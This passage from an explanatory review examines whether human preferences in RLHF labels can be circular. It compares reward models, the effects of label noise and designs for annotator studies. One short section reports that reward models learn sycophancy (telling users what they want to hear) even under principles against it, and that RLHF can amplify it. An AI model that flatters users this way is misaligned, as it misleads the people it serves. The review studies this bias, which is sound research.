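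The general preference model predicted 100% of the choices in all four sets, compared with 50–63% for Bradley-Terry. A single ranking can match at most two of the three choices in a three-way cycle, so Bradley-Terry could have reached at most 67%.

The test shows that the model can represent cyclic preferences, but it isn't evidence that people have them, because the researchers created the cycles by switching criteria between pairs. A developer who recorded which criterion applied to each pair could fit the same choices with one ordinary score per criterion.

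### Training without a best answer

If preferences are circular, no answer has the highest score, so training needs another goal. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* treats training as a game between two policies, where a policy is a language model's set of probabilities for its possible answers. Zhang and colleagues write the goal as:

choose π to maximise the minimum, over all rivals π′, of P(π beats π′)

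The solution is a policy that no rival beats more than half the time. In the 70% circle, a chatbot that always gives the short answer loses 70% of comparisons with one that always gives the warm answer. A chatbot that gives each of the three answers a third of the time wins half of its comparisons against any rival.

This approach can help even when nobody has circular preferences. In Xing's example, A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others, so the solution is always to give A, which is correct. Better results from a flexible preference model are therefore weak evidence that people have circular preferences.

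Random slips do no harm if each pair gets enough labels, because the best answer then wins every majority. They can do harm when each pair has only one label. If a slip creates a circle among three answers and the preference model reproduces it, the resulting equal mixture of the three gives users one of the two worse answers two-thirds of the time. Bradley-Terry scores fitted to those three labels alone would be no better, because they would be tied. But a reward model also learns from thousands of other prompts, and if it can't represent the circle, it has to use them to break the tie.

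### Did the gains come from human cycles?

The general preference model also did better on RewardBench, which checks whether reward models prefer the right answer. With a small language model (Gemma 2B) and two numbers per answer, it scored 80.3%, compared with 74.9% for Bradley-Terry. When *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* retrained both, they scored 81.0% and 79.8%. The lead shrank from 5.4 points to 1.2 because the Bradley-Terry model scored higher than it had originally.

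*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* also describes a model that adds the two approaches together:

log-odds that i beats j = (r_i − r_j) + cyclic term

The first part is an ordinary difference in scores, and the second has the form of the general preference model. The paper splits them because a model with two numbers per answer can't place one answer above every answer in a preference cycle. All the answers it beats must lie within half a turn of it, but the answers in a cycle are spread around the full circle.

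The split model scored highest on RewardBench 2, a newer benchmark in which reward models pick from several answers:

| Reward model (best version) | Gemma 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.93% | 70.10% |
| General preference model | 56.40% | 70.08% |
| Split model | 57.63% | 70.95% |

These gains are more likely to come from added flexibility, or from ordinary variation between training runs, than from cycles in human preferences. The benchmark tests whether a model can tell right answers from wrong ones, and a model that gives each answer a single score could do that perfectly. The paper highlights the split model's lead on questions with several correct answers, but with Llama that lead was 0.98 points, or one question. Removing one of the design's constraints from a larger version raised its score from 70.67% to 71.25%, which is higher than the main version's score.

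The second part isn't purely cyclic either. The theory requires the answers' vectors to average to zero, but in one trained model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51). According to the paper, this part may be capturing some transitive signal.

The most informative results come from training a chatbot with the reward models. After three rounds with the Llama reward models, the chatbot's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 40.6%, whether it was trained with Bradley-Terry scores or the split model. With the split model, it rose to 41.9% when the researchers gave the cyclic part no weight in the first round and only 0.42 in the third, but fell to 38.7% when they emphasised the cyclic part early instead. With the Gemma reward models, the split model beat Bradley-Terry at full cyclic weight, by 43.0% to 40.1%, but reducing the cyclic weight helped here too.

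A more flexible preference model may also be more prone to bias. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, a chatbot trained with the small general preference model won 48.3% of comparisons before adjusting for length, against 44.2% for its Bradley-Terry counterpart. But its answers were 20% longer, and after adjusting for length its win rate was 37.7%, against 42.2% for the counterpart. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the longer answers may be more comprehensive.

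### Random errors in training

Random errors weaken a preference without reversing it. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and annotators flip one label in five at random, A still wins 64% of the labels, but its log-odds fall from 1 to 0.57.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained two reward models on about 160,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset of chatbot conversations, after flipping some of the labels at random. Flipping 10% of the labels reduced accuracy by only 0.9 points. The average gap between the scores of better and worse answers shrank much faster. It halved when 16% of the labels were flipped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. A developer who monitored only accuracy would have seen little sign of the damage.

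With 50% of the labels flipped, the labels contained no information, yet the smaller model tended to score longer answers higher. Wu used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 answers. A reward model trained on the original labels scored the 50% model's choices no higher than random answers, even though the 50% model's own scores for them kept rising as the number of answers grew.

These flip rates are hypothetical. Wu asked 50 participants to justify their choices, but secretly swapped in the answers they had rejected. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, which shows that people can be unaware of what they chose. But the swaps came after the choices, so they don't show how many labels were wrong.

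Other experiments found that label noise does gradual damage. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model still performed well with 25% random labels and fell to about chance level with 100%. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) simulated Bradley-Terry noise that changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. Performance followed the same trend as with clean labels, though less tightly, and the paper suggests that more comparisons are needed for the noise to average out.

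Wu found that flipping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while flipping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. This is hard to explain, because reversing a clear preference should mislead a reward model more than reversing a close call. Wu argues that the model learns more from close pairs, but flipping a clear pair also gives it a large penalty. The result needs replication before developers rely on it.

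### When the correction removes real preferences

Developers can correct for random flips if they know the error rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains a version for direct preference optimization, where e is the error rate:

corrected loss = [(1 − e) × loss for the label − e × loss for the opposite label] / (1 − 2e)

The guide gives 5% to 20% as the typical range for the noise rate e. Suppose 80% of annotators sincerely prefer A and 20% sincerely prefer B. With e set to 20%, the B terms cancel, and the model trains as if everyone preferred A. Reliability weighting can also discount a consistent minority, but here the minority has no influence at all.

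*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. A single error rate for all prompts will therefore correct too strongly on some and too weakly on others.

### Errors with a direction

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that a reward model learns errors as preferences when they consistently favour one kind of answer. In their illustration, an annotator's state shifts the probability of a choice from 50% to 53%. That adds only 0.12 to the log-odds, but if the shift recurs across a whole class of prompts, it gives the favoured style a consistent advantage.

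*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) gives an example in which a language model, Gemma, judged answers under principles that explicitly discouraged sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The reward model fitted to Gemma's choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight. The researchers could see this because their reward model scored named qualities separately. A single overall score would have made the bias much harder to find.

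Training can then strengthen the bias. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that earlier evidence for this was mostly observational. It proposes a theory in which biased comparisons produce a biased reward, which then makes the model more sycophantic.

Some systematic errors have little effect on what a model learns. The reward model in *Beyond Binary Preferences* barely changed when the graded labels contained a systematic shift. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which reviews automatic checks of answers rather than human labels, concludes that systematic errors behave much like noise if the model can't exploit them. In one case, faulty tests passed some wrong programs, which inflated the training reward but didn't change accuracy on new problems. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) found that when a model rewards itself, errors that depend on its own behaviour do substantially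 more harm than the same number of independent errors. For human labels, these results suggest that developers should worry most about errors that reward something a chatbot can easily produce more of, such as length or flattery.

### Should a system reproduce a real cycle?

Suppose an annotator's circle survives every check: short over thorough, thorough over warm, and warm over short.

The classic objection to intransitive preferences is the money pump. Someone with the thorough answer pays a penny to swap it for the short one, another to swap that for the warm one, and a third to get the thorough one back. Every swap followed their preferences, but they have the answer they started with and three fewer pennies.

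Someone who thinks ahead can escape this version. After the first swap they hold the short answer, and they know that if they trade it for the warm one, they will then trade that for the thorough one. They prefer the short answer to the thorough one, so they stop. But a persistent trader can make three offers even if the person refuses some, each time offering the answer they prefer to their current one. The person will accept the third offer whatever they hold by then. Knowing this, they accept the second offer because they will end up with an answer they like better than if they refused, and they accept the first for the same reason. They lose all three pennies despite their foresight.

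The strongest reply is that people don't have to judge each offer separately. Accepting every offer leaves them with the same answer as refusing every offer, but with less money. They can rule that plan out at the start and stick to their decision, although this means turning down a swap they would like at the time. The money pump therefore shows that circular preferences are a bad rule for making a series of trades, but not that any of the three preferences is mistaken.

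The argument matters for an AI agent that buys and exchanges things on a user's behalf, because a trader could exploit the agent in this way. A chatbot answering a question about headaches makes no trades, but it still has to choose an answer, and circular preferences don't identify a best one.

Whether to reproduce the circle then depends on the system's purpose. A model built to predict people's choices should reproduce it. A chatbot built to help people can usually do better. If the circle appears only when annotators see two answers side by side, it doesn't affect a user who sees one answer. If it comes from pooling people with different rankings, each user has a favourite, and asking what they want will serve them better than picking an answer at random. Even a user whose own preferences form a stable circle can say whether they are frightened or in a hurry, which helps the chatbot choose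 an answer.

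## What data would tell the explanations apart?

A study could separate most of the five explanations by having each annotator compare all three pairs among three answers and then repeat the comparisons, but such data are hard to find.

### One study with seven parts

Suppose researchers write a short answer, a thorough answer and a warm answer to each of 200 prompts. For each prompt, five annotators each compare all three pairs of answers, judge other prompts for a while, then compare the same pairs again with the sides swapped. Software records how long each choice takes. On smaller subsets, the researchers repeat pairs several days later, replace "Which answer is better?" with a narrower criterion, or show all three answers at once.

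The explanations predict different results:

| Part of the study | Slip | No settled view | Shifting criterion | Stable circle | Differences between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same pair again | Usually corrected | Same choice half the time | Same choice only if the criterion is the same | Same choice, apart from slips | Each person repeats their own choice |
| Sides swapped | No effect | Choice may follow the side | No effect | No effect | No effect |
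| One criterion named | Slips continue | May provide a basis for choosing | Circles disappear | Circle may disappear, but returns with the open question | Gap shrinks if people had read the question differently |
| All three answers shown | Top of the ranking wins | Random pick | Best by the current criterion wins | Any pick loses to another answer in a pair | Each person picks their own favourite |
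| All three pairs, same person | Some circles, rarely the same one twice | Circle one time in four | Circles come and go | Same circle again | Circles only after pooling |
| Several annotators | Scattered disagreement | Near 50–50 | Disagreement depends on what came before | Others may not share the circle | The same people take the same side on many prompts |
| Response times | Fast misclicks, slow close calls | Neither choice is faster | No fixed pattern | Each choice in the circle is more common and no slower | Each person chooses their favourite faster |

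Swapping the left and right answers in the second round takes no extra effort and keeps a habit of picking one side from being mistaken for a circular preference. Someone who always picks the left answer makes a circle one time in four, and repeats it in the second round if the answers stay in the same positions. Among 1,000 sets of three choices, 50 from such people would add about 12 repeated circles, nearly as many as 50 real circular preferences would. Swapping the sides reverses these people's circles in the second round, so they no longer count as repeats.

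The first two rounds belong in one session because the true-and-error model assumes that preferences stay fixed between them. If people reverse more choices after several days than within the session, the extra reversals suggest that their preferences changed.

Asking a narrower question, such as which answer contains more medical information, should remove circles caused by a shifting criterion. It may also remove a stable circle that arises because each pair draws attention to a different quality. The researchers therefore need to ask the open question again and check whether the same circle returns.

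Showing the annotator all three answers at once is most useful when a circular preference came from a labeling slip. Reversing any one of the three labels removes the circle, and each reversal makes a different answer the best, so the annotator's pick suggests which label was wrong.

To study shifting criteria, researchers also need a record of what each annotator had just read. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest tracking session length, breaks and the recent share of distressing prompts, and checking whether many annotators' choices change together after an event such as new instructions. They caution that researchers can't identify a cause from these records alone. Randomising the order of the prompts would help, because a link between one answer and the next choice would then be hard to explain unless the answer had influenced the choice.

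Response times include time spent reading, so *ResponseRank* (2025) compares them only between examples of similar length. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) estimates where annotators look as they read the prompt and both answers. Such data could show whether an annotator who chose a confident but wrong answer had read the sentence with the error.

### What 6,000 labels would show

The study needs 6,000 labels (200 prompts × 3 pairs × 5 annotators × 2 rounds). These form 1,000 triads, each containing one annotator's choices on all three pairs for one prompt in both rounds.

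Suppose annotators err on 20% of choices. Someone with a ranking makes one circle with probability 0.128 and its reverse with probability 0.032, as calculated earlier. Someone with a circular preference shows it with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 and its reverse with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. Squaring these probabilities gives the chance of seeing the same circle in both rounds:

| True preference | Chance of the same circle twice | If no triads are truly circular | If 5% are |
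|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 0.128² + 0.032² = 0.0174 | 1,000 triads give 17.4 | 950 triads give 16.5 |
| Circle | 0.512² + 0.008² = 0.2622 | 0 | 50 triads give 13.1 |
| Total | | 17.4 | 29.6 |

If the error rate were known and the triads were independent, 26 or more repeated circles would be significant at the 5% level. In a population with 5% true circles, a little over three-quarters of such studies would find that many.

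Fewer than half of the 30 repeated circles would be real, so the researchers should ask about those triads a third time, which takes only 90 more labels. About nine of the 30 triads would show the same circle again, and about seven of those circles would be real.

### How unequal errors change the baseline

The figure of 17 depends on equal error rates. All of these cases have the same 68% test-retest agreement and no true circles:

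| Errors | Same circle twice in 1,000 triads |
|---|---|
| 20% on every pair | 17 |
| 30% on neighbours in the ranking, 6% on top against bottom | 8 |
| 14% on neighbours, 40% on top against bottom | 88 |
| Coin tosses on 64% of triads, no errors on the rest | 20 |

The third case is extreme, but something similar could happen if neighbouring answers differed on one obvious point while the top and bottom answers differed in many ways. A researcher who assumed equal errors would then mistake ordinary slips for many circular preferences.

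Using the same three kinds of answer for every prompt reduces this problem. Each kind of pair, such as short against thorough, then has 1,000 repeats for estimating its error rate. Error rates can still vary between prompts and people, as they did in the kidney study, so the analysis should allow for that.

### Five annotators or two hundred?

The 1,000 triads could come from five people who each judge all 200 prompts, or from 200 people who each judge five. These designs cost the same but provide very different amounts of information, because one person's triads tend to resemble one another.

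Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard formula, the Kish design effect, to show how much information is lost when annotators work in similar conditions. The same formula applies to triads from one person. If each person contributes n triads, and the correlation between one person's triads is ρ, the effective number of triads is the total divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 triads split evenly among five people provide as much information as 48 independent triads. Split among 50 people, they provide as much as 345, and among 200 people, as much as 714. With only five people, variation between people would hide the difference between 17 and 30 repeated circles.

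The value of 0.1 is only an illustration, as nobody has directly measured this correlation among RLHF annotators. But *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for each rater's behaviour across items can greatly increase the number of raters needed. On one safety dataset, the best number per item rose from 40 to 100. It also found that variance increased when separate groups of raters rated separate batches of items, so a study should mix its annotators across prompts.

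### Does monitoring measure care or consistency?

Researchers could also try to prevent errors. Liu and colleagues compare two ways of monitoring annotators: an expert judges some of the same pairs, or the annotator judges some pairs twice.

Comparing an annotator's labels with an expert's works poorly when preferences differ. If both favour the same answer 70% of the time, they agree on only 58% of labels even when both are careful, while an annotator who labels at random would agree with the expert on 50%. Liu and colleagues calculated that on three of four preference datasets, an ideal expert check would need about 100 to 500 labels per annotator to identify careless work with reasonable confidence.

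Repeats avoid this problem because they compare annotators with themselves. In the team's model, an annotator pays attention to a pair with probability η and otherwise tosses a coin. Even when paying attention, they may have to guess, with probability δ. The chance that the two labels match is:

1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

But this formula can't distinguish carelessness from having no preference. An annotator who ignores half of the pairs but has a firm preference on the rest matches 75% of the time, and so does one who reads every pair carefully but has no preference on half of them. A developer who dismissed both would lose a careful annotator.

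Liu and colleagues also analyse bonuses for consistent repeats. In theory, pay that rises steadily with the match rate works better than a single bonus for passing a threshold. Quadrupling the number of repeats cuts the developer's loss from imperfect monitoring to about a quarter with rising pay, but only to a little under half with a single bonus.

They did not test these payments on people. Annotators could earn the full bonus by remembering their earlier choices or always picking the longer answer, so researchers using repeats to measure error shouldn't pay for matches.

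### A payment that punishes circles

Another way to set annotators' pay is to compare their labels with other people's. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) proposes a scheme in which each annotator needs to judge only one pair. Suppose one person compares the short and thorough answers, a second compares the warm answer with the short one, and a third compares the warm answer with the thorough one. The first person gains 2 points if the three labels form a ranking with the warm answer in the middle, loses 2 if they form a circle, and otherwise gets nothing.

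Under the scheme, honest reporting is each person's best strategy if preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity and everyone else is honest. Chen, Feng and Yu tested it on existing data that didn't fit their assumptions perfectly, including sushi preferences, and found that it still rewarded honesty more than misreporting.

The payment would backfire if people shared a real cycle of preferences. If everyone preferred short to thorough, thorough to warm, and warm to short, an honest annotator would always lose 2 points, while one who lied would gain 2. The payment would then remove the pattern the study was looking for.

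### Ties and "no preference"

Letting annotators decline to pick a winner should remove many random choices from the data. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* selected pairs with substantial differences, yet people still chose "about the same" in 148 of the 821 judgments that passed quality checks (18%).

A tie can mean that the answers are equally good, that the annotator has no view, or that choosing would take too much effort. *MultiWorldBench* (2026), which evaluates simulated worlds, separates two of these meanings by offering both "Tie" and "Cannot Judge". Three annotators judged every pair among four systems, so the design also includes the complete triads needed to look for circular preferences.

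To find out whether a tie option removes noise or weak preferences, researchers could ask annotators who declare a tie to pick an answer anyway, then repeat the question. If the two picks match half of the time, as random picks would, dropping the ties loses little information. If they match 70% of the time, some of the annotators who declared a tie had a preference.

### Training people to fit the model

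In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change people's choices to fit the statistical model, rather than changing the model as developers usually do.

Participants learned a game in which a vehicle gains and loses points as it crosses a grid, then compared pairs of short paths. The researchers tried to steer them towards one of two rules, either choosing the path that earned more points or choosing the path that came closer to the best possible play. The two rules can lead to different choices, for example when one path collects a coin but leads away from the goal. A control group received no steering.

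| Intervention | People per group | Moved towards points earned? | Moved towards best play? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show each path's score under the rule | 39–43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Train people to use the rule | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Train them, then test them on a different game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Change only the question | 9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | Not significantly |

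In the last experiment, the control group read "Which path do you prefer?" and the other groups read "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The change in wording had a small effect on the labels, though not always the intended one. In a version of the game with random events, a question meant to steer people towards a third rule had no significant effect in that direction, but significantly moved them towards best play.

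Training may have failed in the different game because of fatigue. People who had learned the best-play rule reported more difficulty focusing than those who had learned to count points. The control group's choices already fitted the best-play rule fairly well, which also left less room for improvement.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they changed how people express their goals, not the goals themselves. That claim is reasonable in a game where everyone has learned the same point values. Annotators judging chatbot answers share no such values, so nobody could check whether training had made their labels more faithful to what they wanted. The researchers could also move people towards either of two conflicting rules, so a rule's good fit after training is not evidence that it describes untrained preferences.

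Labels that fit a preference rule better don't guarantee a better reward model. Training people to count points made their labels fit the points rule better, but the reward functions learned from those labels performed worse than the ones learned from the control group's labels. The researchers attribute this to a limit on what can be learned about rewards from the points rule.

Whether training reduces error depends on the purpose of the labels. If annotators are applying a developer's medical standard, teaching them the standard removes mistakes. If they are supposed to represent patients, teaching them to score each answer and choose the higher score could remove a real cycle in their preferences. A study can check for this by including an untrained group and by later asking the trained annotators which answer they would rather receive.

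### Getting the most from a few repeats

The memory study paid $14 an hour. At that rate, 6,000 labels would cost about $2,800 in wages if each comparison took two minutes, and about $14,600 if each took the 10.4 minutes that people needed for hard comparisons in the study by Feng and colleagues. Larger collections already exist, such as the 12,500 comparisons in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), for which 25 people judged each of 10 pairs of answers for each of 50 prompts.

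Advice on how to divide a fixed labeling budget depends on the goal. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) found that spreading labels across many items predicted a panel's verdicts better than concentrating them on a few, and that a second label on an item added less than half as much information as the first. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that comparisons between two AI models can be more reproducible with fewer items and as many as 100 responses per item. Neither result concerns repeated judgments by the same person, which are needed to search for circular preferences.

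When few judgments can be repeated, the most useful design has one person judge all three pairs among three responses, repeats complete triads with the sides swapped, and has many annotators overlap on the same prompts. Repeating isolated pairs gives an error rate but can't show whether a preference cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) recurs.

Researchers can reduce the number of labels further by repeating only the triads that were circular in the first round, since a circle can't appear twice unless it appeared the first time. With 20% errors and no true circles, about 160 of the 1,000 triads would be circular in that round. Repeating those takes about 480 labels instead of 3,000 and finds every repeated circle that the full design would have found.

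However, the researchers can't estimate the error rate from the circular triads alone, because people with a ranking must have made at least one mistake to produce them. Their repeated labels would match only 56% of the time instead of 68%, suggesting an error rate of about 33%. The researchers therefore also need to collect repeat labels for a random sample of triads. With 200 random triads, the whole study would take about 4,000 labels instead of 6,000. But the baseline would be less certain, ranging from about 14 to 21 repeated circles instead of 16 to 19, even if every label is independent.

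Ghafouri and colleagues likewise argue that small sets of repeated items can be useful when full testing is too expensive. They leave open how much testing is enough to improve the data.

### What would remain hidden

Some developers can't repeat questions. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) consider labels from people who compare two answers during their own chatbot conversations. To find attentive users, they propose generating the two answers with models of different quality and checking how often each user picks the better model's answer. But a user who picks it 60% of the time may be fully attentive and prefer it 60% of the time, or may always prefer it but pay attention only 20% of the time and otherwise choose at random. Cai and Li resolve this by assuming that all users share a known preference rate, so their method can misclassify users with unusual tastes as inattentive.

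Even with the full design, repeated judgments can't show that someone reads "helpful" as "informative". They also can't distinguish a circular preference with errors from a ranking that changes at random before every choice.

A bias that affects everyone throughout the study, such as one caused by constant strain at work, is also hard to detect. Only a comparison with people working under different conditions could reveal it.

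The study could also create some of the circles it finds, as Birnbaum's 2021 experiment may have done. Giving each person only a few prompts reduces this risk.
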